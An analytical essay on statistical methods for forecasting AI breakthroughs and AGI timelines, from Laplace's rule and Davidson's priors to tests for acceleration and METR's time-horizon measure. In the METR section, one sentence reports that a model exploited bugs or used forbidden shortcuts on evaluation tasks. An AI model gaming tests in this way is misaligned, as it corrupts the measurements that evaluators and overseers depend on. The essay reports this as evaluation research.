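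### Laplace's rule and the length of a trial

Many forecasters use an older formula, Laplace's rule of succession. It treats history as a series of trials with an unknown chance of success and starts by assuming that every chance from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. After S successes in N trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is

$$\frac{S+1}{N+2}$$

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of an event from its observed frequency, after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. If each year is a trial, three breakthroughs in 14 years give a 4/16, or 25 percent, chance of one in the next year. If that year passes without one, the chance for the following year falls to 4/17. Multiplying the yearly chances of no breakthrough over five years gives 28 percent, so the chance of at least one is 72 percent, or 60 percent without counting AlexNet.

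Using a year as the trial length is arbitrary, and the choice can change the estimate. Sevilla and Erdil imagine two seismologists in a region that has had no earthquake for a decade. One treats the decade as a single failed trial and finds a 67 percent chance that the next decade will be quiet too. The other treats it as ten failed yearly trials and gets 52 percent. They disagree because they unknowingly started from different priors. Before seeing any data, the first seismologist's prior gave a quiet decade a probability of one half, while the second's gave it one in eleven.

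As the trials get shorter, the answer approaches one half, which Lindy's law also gives. Sevilla and Erdil therefore recommend always using the gamma-Poisson formula with a virtual success added, which they call the time-invariant version of Laplace's rule. The exponent is the number of events plus one if the window is fixed in advance. If the window starts with an event, the virtual success replaces that event in the count, so the exponent is the number of events.

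| Model | Three events counted | AlexNet dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Known rate | 66% | 51% |
| Uncertain rate, no virtual success | 60% | 46% |
| Laplace's rule, yearly trials | 72% | 60% |
| Laplace's rule, monthly trials | 71% | 60% |
| Time-invariant version, with virtual success | 71% | 60% |

With two or three events on record, the length of the trial hardly affects the probability, but adding the virtual success raises it substantially, by about as much as dropping AlexNet lowers it. Sevilla and Erdil's article includes the virtual success in its summary but leaves it out of a worked example with three Chilean earthquakes, which gives a 62 percent chance of another in 7.5 years. Including it would have given 77 percent.

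More data would reduce the disagreement between priors. With 14 Chilean earthquakes since 1906, for example, the scale-invariant prior gives 56 percent and yearly Laplace gives 60 percent. No list of large AI breakthroughs is that long, so the choice of prior will keep affecting the forecast for decades.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Laplace's rule does worst with events that have never happened. *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession* attributes this to the 50 percent chance of success that the rule gives the first trial. Applied to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 1956, when the field was founded, the rule would have given a 50 percent chance of success within a year and a 91 percent chance within ten.

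Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, replaced that starting point with one based on the history of other technologies. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. His model has four inputs:

- the start of the period in which failures count as evidence, usually 1956
- the definition of a trial, such as a calendar year
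- the probability that the first trial succeeds
- the number of virtual successes, which controls how fast that probability falls after failures

If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, then after n failures the chance on the next trial is

$$\frac{1}{N+n/v}$$

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) illustrates the effect of the number of virtual successes with an example in which the first trial has a 1/100 chance of succeeding. After 100 failures, the next trial's chance falls to 1/200 with one virtual success, but only to 1/110 with ten.

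Davidson compared AGI with four reference classes, including ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, inventions that transformed work and society, and well-known mathematical conjectures. His 11 examples of the first class took a median of 75 years. He considered the arguments from all four weak, and settled on an initial chance of AGI between 1/1000 and 1/100 a year, with a central value of 1/300. After 64 years without success, the central value gives a 1/364 chance for the next year and a 4 percent chance of AGI by 2036. Laplace's rule gives 20 percent for the same period.

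He then changed the definition of a trial. If each trial is a 1 percent increase in the total number of researcher-years spent on AI, the central estimate is 8 percent. If it is a 1 percent increase in the largest amount of computation used to develop a system, the estimate is 15 percent. Both quantities were growing quickly, so these definitions allow many more trials by 2036. His final estimates average the three definitions and give some weight to the possibility that AGI is impossible.

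| Input or output | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success in the first year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on a start in 2000 instead of 1956 | 0% | 15% | 80% |
| Starting weight, trials measured in years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Starting weight, trials measured in research effort | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Starting weight, trials measured in computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Starting weight, AGI can never be built | 20% | 10% | 10% |
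| Resulting chance of AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| Resulting chance of AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The first-trial probability affects the estimate most and has the least evidence behind it. Past failures affect the estimate less than many sceptics suppose. Davidson found that the lack of AGI since 1956 cannot by itself push the estimated probability of AGI by 2036 much below 5 percent. To get a much lower figure, a forecaster has to assume, before counting those failures, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

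The same method works for breakthroughs that have precedents. With yearly trials, one virtual success and two breakthroughs in the 14 years after AlexNet, a first-trial probability of 1/2 gives the same 60 percent five-year chance as Laplace's rule. A first-trial probability of 1/10 lowers that chance to 46 percent, and 1/50 lowers it to 21 percent. Two breakthroughs are too little evidence to outweigh a forecaster's strong initial opinion.

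### Five years after Davidson's report

Davidson also calculated that his central estimate for AGI by 2036 would fall from 8.0 to 4.6 percent if 2025 passed without AGI. Much of the drop comes from the shorter period, because only 11 of the 16 years to 2036 would remain. In the version with yearly trials, the estimate falls from 4.2 to 2.9 percent, while the chance of AGI in the next year barely changes, from 1/364 to 1/369.

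Other inputs have grown faster than Davidson assumed. For the largest training run in 2036, he considered a conservative budget of \$100 million and an aggressive one of \$100 billion, with computation becoming 100 times cheaper. Compared with GPT-3, whose cost he put at \$4.6 million, the conservative scenario implies roughly 2,200 times as much computation after 16 years, and the aggressive one 2.2 million times as much. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. If the largest runs grew at that pace, they would reach the conservative scenario's level in five and a half years and the aggressive one's in just over ten. Davidson's central growth rate for researcher-years was 11 percent a year, far below the recent growth in staff at the leading AI companies. Those companies are only part of the field, but they use most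 of the computation.

In Davidson's model, faster growth means more trials per year. Success, if it comes, therefore comes sooner, and each further year without AGI is stronger evidence that the task is hard.

The model uses only the fact that AGI does not yet exist and ignores how close current systems are, a limitation that matters more now than in 2021. Davidson thought this made his near-term probabilities too high, since the systems of the time were far from AGI. Judging by the companies' figures on automated research, it could make them too low in 2026. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Davidson's later Full Takeoff Model instead estimates how much training computation AGI would need and how far automating AI research would shorten the wait.

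### Several breakthroughs in a row

Human-level AI might need more than one further breakthrough. If they arrive one after another at a constant rate λ, the chance of having at least n of them within t years is

$$P(\text{at least } n)=1-\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}\frac{e^{-\lambda t}(\lambda t)^j}{j!}$$

The sum is the probability that too few breakthroughs occur. At 0.2 breakthroughs a year, a round figure close to the observed rate, a forecaster expects two in ten years. The chance of at least one breakthrough in that time is 86 percent. The chance of at least two is 59 percent, and the chance of at least three is 32 percent.

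An uncertain rate makes long sequences take even longer, because a low rate delays every step. The table compares the median waits. The last two columns use two events in 14 years, with no virtual success added.

| Breakthroughs required | 0.2 a year, known | 2 in 14 years, known | 2 in 14 years, uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 years | 4.9 years | 5.8 years |
| 2 | 8.4 years | 11.7 years | 14.0 years |
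| 3 | 13.4 years | 18.7 years | 22.3 years |

The median wait for three breakthroughs is almost four times the median wait for one. A single wait is often short, and its median is well below its mean. Over several waits, the short and long ones partly cancel out, so the median total is proportionally closer to the mean. At 0.2 breakthroughs a year, the mean waits for one, two and three breakthroughs are 5, 10 and 15 years.

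Davidson reached an apparently opposite conclusion. When he modelled AGI as a set of independent achievements that must all happen, his estimated probability of AGI by 2036 rose. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, it was 4.2 percent for a single achievement, 5.4 percent for two and 6.9 percent for 100.

Davidson held the chance of AGI within the first 100 years fixed. Requiring several achievements makes success very unlikely in the early decades, which shifts more of that fixed probability to later years, including those before 2036. He also assumed nothing about how many achievements were complete by 2020, so the model allowed for the possibility that only one was missing. Additional requirements lengthen the wait only if the forecaster believes several are still unmet.

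### An uncertain number of breakthroughs

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) examines how the prospect of transformative AI affects interest rates today, which requires a probability of its arrival in each future year. In the paper's model, each month is a trial that may produce a breakthrough, and transformative AI arrives with the nth breakthrough, where n is unknown.

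If the monthly chance p were known, the month of the nth success would follow a negative binomial distribution. Maresca lets p vary according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b. The probability that the nth breakthrough comes in month m is then

$$P(m\mid n)=\binom{m-1}{n-1}\frac{B(a+n,\;b+m-n)}{B(a,b)}$$

The first factor is the number of ways to arrange the earlier n − 1 breakthroughs among the earlier m − 1 months. B is the beta function, and the ratio comes from averaging over all possible values of p. Finally, Maresca assigns a probability to each n between a minimum and a maximum and adds up the results.

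Uncertainty about n, the number of missing breakthroughs, makes both early and late completion more likely. Suppose breakthroughs arrive at a known rate of 0.2 a year. A forecaster who is certain that two are missing gets a 26 percent chance of having both within five years and a 91 percent chance within twenty. If one, two and three are equally likely, the chances of having all the missing breakthroughs are 33 and 88 percent. The ten-year figure is 59 percent in both cases.

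Maresca justifies the beta distribution by saying that breakthroughs differ in difficulty. But in its standard form, the model draws p once and applies it to all n breakthroughs, so the distribution represents a forecaster's uncertainty about how hard the whole sequence is. The model would need a separate p for each breakthrough to represent an easy one followed by an extremely hard one.

Maresca also simplifies the far end of the forecast, stopping at 60 years and assigning all remaining probability to transformative AI never arriving. With the uncertain rate in the table above and three breakthroughs required, 16 percent of the probability lies beyond 60 years. The model would count all of this as "never", although part of it represents arrival after 60 years.

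Maresca fitted the curves to existing forecasts by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and the forecasting site Metaculus, so the model restates those forecasts and provides no independent evidence about dates. He does not report the fitted values. Many combinations of n and p could produce similar curves, so a good fit cannot show how many breakthroughs the forecasters had in mind. The choice of forecast still strongly affects the results of his economic model. When control of AI labour is proportional to wealth, one-year interest rates start at about 10 percent under Cotra's timeline and 16 percent under the Metaculus one.

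Maresca's simulated households shift probability to later years when a year passes without transformative AI, but they do not update when a breakthrough occurs. Maresca suggests adding that update as an extension. It would matter in practice, because a breakthrough leaves fewer still to be made and is evidence that breakthroughs are easier to find than expected.

### Searching in parallel

So far each breakthrough has had to come after the one before. Laboratories could instead pursue several at once, such as better memory and better learning from experience, if neither depends on the other. The wait then lasts until the slowest search succeeds. If each of n independent searches succeeds at rate λ, the chance that all have succeeded within t years is (1 − e<sup>−λt</sup>)<sup>n</sup>.

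The benefit depends on where the researchers come from, as a comparison of the median waits shows.

| Breakthroughs required | One after another, 0.2 a year | In parallel, 0.2 a year each | In parallel, 0.2 a year split equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 years | 3.5 years | 3.5 years |
| 2 | 8.4 years | 6.1 years | 12.3 years |
| 3 | 13.4 years | 7.9 years | 23.7 years |

In the third column, each search gets as much effort as the whole field previously spent on one, so three searches need three times the effort. In the last column, the field divides its existing effort among the searches, and researchers who finish early do not join the remaining ones. If they do join, the total rate stays at 0.2 a year and the median wait for all three is 13.4 years, the same as when the searches run one after another.

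Parallel work therefore saves time only if it adds effort or makes the effort more productive. Spreading out could plausibly make effort more productive by reducing duplicated work, but Lu and colleagues found a trend towards concentration since 2017.

### How many breakthroughs experts think are missing

These models need a value for n, and prominent researchers disagree on whether it is zero. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article from the news site Transformer, quotes two who think something is missing. Before leaving Meta, Yann LeCun said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by ..." (large language models). Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and worked on AlexNet, described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and said the field was now returning to an age of research, with bigger computers.

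LeCun's alternative has two parts. A "world model" would learn how the world behaves from sights and sounds as well as text, predicting an abstract summary of what comes next instead of every pixel or word. A second system would act, observe the consequences and learn from them. A robot using V-JEPA 2, an early model of this type from Meta, moved objects it had not seen before. The model is an invention, but it has not yet changed what most of the field works on. LeCun's plan could require one further breakthrough or several, depending on how a forecaster divides it.

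Sam Altman of OpenAI has taken both sides. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes him as betting that some other architecture would improve on the Transformer as much as the Transformer improved on the LSTM. Fourteen months earlier, Altman had claimed that OpenAI knew how to build AGI in the usual sense of the term, which implies that n is zero.

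Marcus, who has long argued that scaling will not lead to AGI, reads Altman's newer remark as a concession, but Altman said only that there was a large gain to find. AGI could still be reached without that gain, more slowly. Marcus also names Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among those who have lost faith in pure scaling, but doesn't quote him giving a number.

Continued progress in 2026, such as the rise in automated research at Anthropic, counts against the stronger view that systems built on language models have stopped improving. It does not refute LeCun's statement, which is about scaling alone, because companies now also rely on post-training and on extra computation at the time of use.

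The shift towards post-training fits Sutskever's account better, since it came from new methods as well as larger budgets. His sharp boundary in 2025 is less well supported, because reasoning models appeared in 2024, during his age of scaling, and the news site Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. Altman's bet on a new architecture can't be tested yet because he named no candidate.

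Several of these people also have a stake in the answer. LeCun has founded a company, AMI Labs, to build world models, and Altman's company spends heavily on scaling. Their views are informative because they know the technical obstacles well, but a forecaster can't simply average them as if they were independent estimates.

The case for zero can hold even if scaling eventually stops working. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that new paradigms have tended to take over when extra computation stopped improving the old one's results. Language models still improve with extra computation, so laboratories have little reason to risk a new design yet. When those gains stop, he expects a few months of confusion while laboratories try existing proposals, after which progress would resume from where it had halted. On this view, n can be one or more without adding much delay. The argument depends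 on a suitable proposal being ready when laboratories need it. Counts of past breakthroughs cannot test this assumption because they record when a method succeeded but not how urgently anyone was looking for it.

LeCun, Sutskever and Altman give no numbers, but they indicate how large a breakthrough they have in mind. Altman's architecture would be as large a step as the Transformer, and LeCun wants to replace the language model altogether. A rate of 0.2 a year is too high for breakthroughs of that size, because it comes from a list that counts large language models separately from the Transformer. Counting only deep learning and the Transformer since 1990 gave about 0.05 a year. At that rate, the median wait for one breakthrough is 14 years, about as long as the median wait for three at 0.2 a year.

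## Testing whether breakthroughs are speeding up

All of these waits are calculated as if breakthroughs arrive no faster now than they used to. The dates on Alexander's list are only weak evidence of a speedup. The gaps between deep learning (2010), the Transformer (2017), RLHF (2022) and reasoning (2024) are seven, five and two years, but even at a constant rate there is a one in six chance that each gap is shorter than the one before, because every ordering of three gaps is equally likely. About two years have also passed since reasoning, so the current gap will probably be longer than the last.

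### Acceleration from a falling threshold

Gaps can also shrink because the compiler of a list accepts smaller and smaller events. Suppose a field makes its first discovery at time 1, which adds one unit of knowledge. Suppose also that each later discovery comes after a shorter gap but adds half as much as the one before.

| Date | Gap before it | Knowledge added | Knowledge added per unit of time |
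|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 3/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 11/6 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0.75 |
| 25/12 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0.50 |
| 137/60 | 1/5 | 1/16 | 0.31 |
| 49/20 | 1/6 | 1/32 | 0.19 |

The discoveries come at ever shorter intervals, but the growth of knowledge slows down and the total never reaches two units. Someone compiling a list of breakthroughs with a fixed threshold of 1/16 of a unit would record five, each sooner after the last, and then none. Lowering the threshold to 1/32 could add the sixth discovery and make the acceleration appear to continue.

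A slower decline in the size of discoveries is harder to notice. If each discovery added 1 percent less than the last, the same dates would reflect a real acceleration for about the first hundred discoveries. After that, their shrinking size would outweigh the shorter gaps between them.

The economist Silverberg (2005), in *When is a Wave a Wave?*, dated eras of naval dominance by the years in which a few navies held a large enough share of the world's fleet. Changing that threshold changed which eras appeared and how long they lasted.

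The gaps between listed AI breakthroughs are shrinking, but forecasters can't easily tell whether progress is speeding up or the list now includes smaller advances. To tell, they would need to compare the size of each breakthrough on a common scale. Gundlach and colleagues measured the gain from the Transformer, but not the gains from RLHF and reasoning.

### Testing a short list for a trend

If breakthroughs arrive at a constant rate, they are equally likely to fall anywhere in the window, so their average date should be close to the window's midpoint. If the rate is rising, the average date should be later. The table shows the results of this test for the worked list of breakthroughs (deep learning in 2012, the Transformer, RLHF and reasoning) and for two variants of the list, with each event dated to the middle of its year.

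| List | Window | Midpoint | Average date | Chance of an average this late at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four breakthroughs | January 1990 to October 2026 | 2008.4 | 2019.3 | 2% |
| The same four, plus speech recognition, Deep Blue, Google's translation system and Watson | January 1990 to October 2026 | 2008.4 | 2010.8 | 26% |
| The Transformer, RLHF and reasoning | Mid-2012 to October 2026 | 2019.6 | 2021.5 | 22% |

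With four breakthroughs since 1990, the test rejects a constant rate at the usual 5 percent level. That result depends entirely on the first 22 years having no breakthroughs, which is true only because the compiler rejected the four older candidates. The evidence for acceleration within the deep learning era is weak.

Comparing the years before and after 2012 would not show whether breakthroughs are speeding up, because the forecaster would have chosen 2012 after seeing what happened then. In *Long Waves*, a survey of research on economic cycles, Silverberg (2003) criticises earlier economists for a similar mistake. They divided history into periods and compared the number of innovations in each, a method that can merely pick out random stretches of high and low activity.

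The trend estimate is also very imprecise. For N events scattered over T years, the standard error of the estimated annual growth in the arrival rate is roughly √(12/N)/T. For four events in almost 37 years, that is 4.7 percentage points. Four events would seldom be enough to distinguish an arrival rate that doubled every 15 years from one that didn't grow.

### Two centuries of basic innovations

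Economists have run the same kind of test on much longer lists. Some believed that booms and slumps follow a cycle of about 50 years, driven by clusters of basic innovations, which are inventions important enough to create new industries. *Breaking the waves* (Silverberg and Verspagen, 2003) tested whether such clusters exist.

De Groot and Franses (2005) described the data in *Cycles in basic innovations* and later reused them. Silverberg and Verspagen merged two existing lists, counting every innovation once and using the earlier date where the lists disagreed. Their merged list gives a yearly count from 1764 to 1976, ranging from zero to eight. The trend that de Groot and Franses fitted implies more than 200 innovations in total. If the innovations arrived independently, that is enough to reduce the standard error of the annual growth rate to about 0.1 percentage points.

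Silverberg and Verspagen used Poisson regression, which treats each year's count as a draw from a Poisson distribution whose average can change over time. With a curved trend, the expected count λ<sub>t</sub> in year t is

$$\ln \lambda_t=a+bt+ct^2$$

The rate is constant if b and c are both zero. It grows exponentially if b is positive and c is zero. A nonzero c lets that growth speed up or slow down.

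To test for clustering, they compared this model with a negative binomial one, in which the rate also varies at random around the trend. In a Poisson distribution the variance equals the mean. In the negative binomial, it is larger:

$$\text{variance}=\lambda_t+\alpha\lambda_t^2$$

where α measures the strength of the random clustering. Statisticians call this excess variance overdispersion.

According to Silverberg's survey, his earlier tests with Lehnert showed that the arrival rate grew by 0.5 to 1 percent a year, doubling every 70 to 140 years. In the regressions, a curved trend with random clustering fitted significantly better than a pure Poisson model, even one with a more complicated trend. Silverberg and Verspagen found no regular cycle and no sign that one burst of innovation set off another. They concluded that the evidence supports only the weakest version of the clustering hypothesis,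 overdispersion, and that advocates of innovation-driven long waves had overstated the case.

Basic innovations became more frequent, but slowly and in irregular bursts. The bursts make acceleration harder to detect, because a random cluster near the end of a window looks like a rising trend. If the variance is twice the mean, a forecaster needs about twice as many events for the same precision. The 2 percent figure in the table of AI breakthroughs assumes no clustering, so it overstates the evidence.

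The historical trend also has weaknesses. Silverberg notes that there is no objective way to identify radical innovations, that their dates are often disputed, and that counting them all equally is hard to justify. Some of the growth could come from fuller records of later periods, as with Epoch's database of AI models.

De Groot and Franses reached a different conclusion from the same data. They fitted a trend of about 1.05 percent a year and reported five cycles, lasting 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years. If the cycles were real, a forecaster could use them to predict when the next burst would come.

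The evidence for these cycles is thin. De Groot and Franses tried every cycle length from 1 to 66 years and kept the five that fitted best. In their final model, the 13-year and 34-year cycles were not statistically significant (p-values of 0.11 and 0.34), and the p-values for the other three were not corrected for the number of lengths tried. The 61-year cycle would still be significant after that correction, but the data contain only three and a half repetitions of it. They also assumed a straight trend on the logarithmic scale and did not allow for random clustering, so an apparent long cycle could actually be a curved trend.

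### When each idea hastens the next

If AI systems do the research, the arrival rate of breakthroughs may rise with each discovery rather than with time. Li and colleagues modeled this feedback in their October 2026 paper. They started from the idea production function under full automation and replaced its smooth growth with separate ideas that arrive at random times.

In the main version, each idea multiplies the efficiency of AI software by the same factor, 1 + h. The arrival rate of ideas is proportional to efficiency raised to a power ε. If the rate is q<sub>0</sub> at the start, then after k ideas it is

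$$q_k=q_0e^{k\ell},\qquad \ell=\varepsilon\ln(1+h)$$

so ℓ is the rise in the logarithm of the rate with each idea. With the central estimates of Chan and colleagues, ε is 0.39, and an idea that doubles efficiency has an ℓ of 0.27. Each idea shortens the average gap by the same factor, and gaps that shrink in this way have a finite sum, so the model fits infinitely many ideas into a finite time. Li and colleagues call the end of that time the explosion, and they present its dates as illustrations of the mathematics, with no claim to forecast AI.

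They then worked out how many ideas an observer must see to tell this process from one with a constant rate. For small ℓ, the number is approximately

$$n\approx\frac{(12z^2)^{1/3}}{\ell^{2/3}}$$

where z depends on the error the observer will accept. For a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and a 5 percent chance of missing a real acceleration, z is 1.645, and the top of the fraction is 3.19. If ℓ is 0.1, so that each event raises the rate by about 10.5 percent, the bottom is 0.215 and n is about 15. The short lists of AI breakthroughs contain three to six.

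The cube root arises because early waits carry almost no information. After k events, the logarithms of the two possible rates differ by kℓ, and the evidence from the next wait grows with the square of that difference. The sum of those squares over n waits is about ℓ²n³/3. The two hypotheses can be distinguished when ℓ²n³/12 reaches z², and solving for n gives the rule. The number of events needed therefore depends much more on the size of the acceleration than on the strictness of the test. Lowering the accepted error to 1 percent raises the number from 15 to 19, while lowering ℓ to 0.01 raises it from 15 to 69.

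In the four cases that Li and colleagues calculated exactly, the true minimum is up to two events higher than the formula gives. In the most extreme case, each idea makes AI ten times as efficient and multiplies the arrival rate by almost 2.5. Even then, the observer needs five complete waits between events, and Alexander's four events since 2010 provide only three.

### What the detection rule assumes

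The observer's main advantage over AI forecasters in this test is knowing the baseline rate q<sub>0</sub> in advance. Even among the short lists, estimates of the arrival rate for AI breakthroughs range from about 0.05 to 0.2 a year. When the baseline is unknown, a few quick arrivals could mean either that the rate is rising or that it was high all along. Li and colleagues suggest, without a proof, that the test then requires about 1.59 times as many events, or 24 instead of 15.

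The observer also knows how large ℓ would be if breakthroughs were speeding up. If ℓ could be any positive number, no test with a fixed number of events would be reliable, because a small enough ℓ is almost indistinguishable from zero.

In the model, any acceleration begins at the start of the record, whereas a forecaster would be looking for an unknown starting point, such as the year when AI systems began to contribute seriously to research. The observer in the model also makes a single decision after n events. Someone who repeats the test after every major release will have more than a 5 percent chance of a false alarm.

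Defining an idea is also difficult. The model assumes that waits between ideas follow an exponential distribution, as they do between single events in a Poisson process. If a breakthrough consists of several smaller ideas, the waits between breakthroughs are more regular than exponential waits, so the rule doesn't apply directly to a list of breakthroughs.

### Few large ideas or many small ones

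The size of the ideas also affects how predictable the explosion is. The table uses the exact results of Li and colleagues. Every row has ε = 0.39 and starts at the same average pace, equivalent to efficiency doubling every 4.5 months.

| Efficiency gain per idea | Rise in arrival rate per idea | Time to explosion, 5th to 95th percentile | Ideas needed for detection | Average time left at detection |
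|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 15.5 to 17.9 months | 130 | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 3.8% | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 30 | 5.6 months |
| 100% | 31% | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 9 | 1.7 months |
| 900% | 145% | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 5 | 0.3 months |

When each idea adds 1 percent, the time until the explosion is the sum of hundreds of short waits, so unusually long and short ones largely cancel out. The first wait alone makes up 59 percent of the expected total when each idea brings a tenfold improvement. A single exponentially distributed wait can easily be a third of its average length or twice that average, and too few waits follow for the differences to even out.

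An acceleration is also harder to detect early when ideas are large, because five large ideas take longer to arrive than 130 small ones. If progress depends on rare, large breakthroughs, an observer who tracks only arrival times would not detect the acceleration until it was nearly over.

Uncertainty about ε spreads the dates further. Li and colleagues use a distribution that matches one of the wide intervals Chan and colleagues report for the returns to research effort. This gives a 74 percent chance that returns exceed 1, the condition for an explosion. If returns do exceed 1, the median time to an explosion is about 17 months in a version without random arrivals, with a 15 percent chance that it takes more than five years. The mean time is infinite, as it was under Lindy's law, because returns barely above 1 lead to extremely long waits.

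### Deployment delays

The explosion requires every idea to speed up research immediately. Suppose instead that a new idea improves the automated researchers only after a fixed delay, such as three months for training and deployment. During the next three months, the size of the workforce depends only on ideas that already exist, so it is finite and can produce only finitely many new ideas. The same is true of every three-month period after that, so the workforce can't produce infinitely many ideas in a finite time.

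Growth can still be extremely fast. With a three-month delay and the central estimates of Chan and colleagues, Li and colleagues find that the logarithm of efficiency eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, software that had become a thousand times as efficient would be a million times as efficient 6.4 months later, and a trillion times as efficient after another 6.4 months. The result applies only to systems in which all the feedback is delayed.

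A curve that reaches infinity on a particular date is a poor basis for a forecast, even if it fits past data well. In 1960, as Li and colleagues recall, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted such a curve to two thousand years of world population and calculated that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow within about a decade.

### Counting more frequent events

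At a constant rate of 0.2 breakthroughs a year, 15 of them would take 75 years. If the rate started at 0.2 and each breakthrough raised it with an ℓ of 0.1, they would still take about 41 years on average. A forecaster who wants an answer sooner has to count something that happens more often, such as new records on a fixed task, notable models or published results.

More frequent events are usually less important, and they may not follow the same pattern as major ones. In Silverberg's model, clustering increases with the size of the innovations. This fits the evidence that patent counts are fairly smooth while counts of radical innovations fluctuate. A steady rise in small improvements is therefore weak evidence about the timing of large ones.

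It is also unclear which published results should count as one event. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased AI model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Li and colleagues, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day later because of a sign error. The number of new results could be 719, counting manuscripts, or 372, counting families, but neither is a count of breakthroughs.

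METR's histories of progress on fixed tasks, such as training nanoGPT, avoid some of this ambiguity because each entry has a measurable gain. Adding up the logarithms of the gains also prevents a falling threshold for inclusion from looking like acceleration, since a hundred tiny improvements add little to the total. But the total can rise steadily without any large invention, and progress on one small model may not reflect a method whose advantage, like the Transformer's, appears mostly at large scale.

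## Extrapolating capability trends instead of counting breakthroughs

Three to six breakthroughs are too few to show whether invention is speeding up, so many forecasters extrapolate a measure of what AI systems can do instead. They fit a line to the measure's past values and extend it. The data already reflect the effects of past inventions, so forecasters don't need to list them. But the method assumes that new inventions will arrive as often, and add as much, as they did in the years used for the fit.

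### METR's time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and averages their successful times. An AI system then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve for the probability p that the system succeeds at a task that takes a person t minutes:

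$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha-\beta\log_2 t$$

A more capable system has a higher α, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When p is one half, the left side is zero, so the 50 percent time horizon is 2<sup>α/β</sup> minutes. The horizon measures task difficulty, and the AI system usually finishes much faster than a person would. In METR's example, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

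METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the trend (METR, 2026).

| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (old estimates for models before 2023) |
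| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Some of the speedup in the last column comes from the choice of tasks. The new task set lowered the horizon estimates for two GPT-4 versions by 35 and 57 percent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent, which makes the line between them steeper.

The newest values are at the limit of what the tasks can measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives METR's estimates as about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026 with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. In the January version, only 31 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them.

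The uncertainty is large even below that limit. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting errors in the human times might lower the leading systems' horizons by about 30 percent, though it could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60 percent. Cheating is a newer problem. In June, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs or used forbidden shortcuts more often than any public model it had tested on the same setup, so the model's estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts.

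Equal steps on METR's chart may not represent equal gains in capability either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-estimated the difficulty of all 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI systems. Difficulty rose steadily with the time humans needed, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly changed. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they see no reason to expect the same relationship between time and difficulty to hold for longer tasks.

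A horizon also applies only to the kind of task used to measure it. METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, adds longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially. But when METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

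### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks instead of relying on one set of tasks. Its statistical model treats the expected score of system i on benchmark j as

$$\sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i-b_j)\big)$$

where σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, θ<sub>i</sub> is the system's ability, b<sub>j</sub> is the benchmark's difficulty, and a<sub>j</sub> determines how sharply scores rise with ability. Fitting everything together puts systems on one scale even if they never took the same tests, provided that other systems link those tests. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Unlike an hour of human work, a point has no meaning outside the index.

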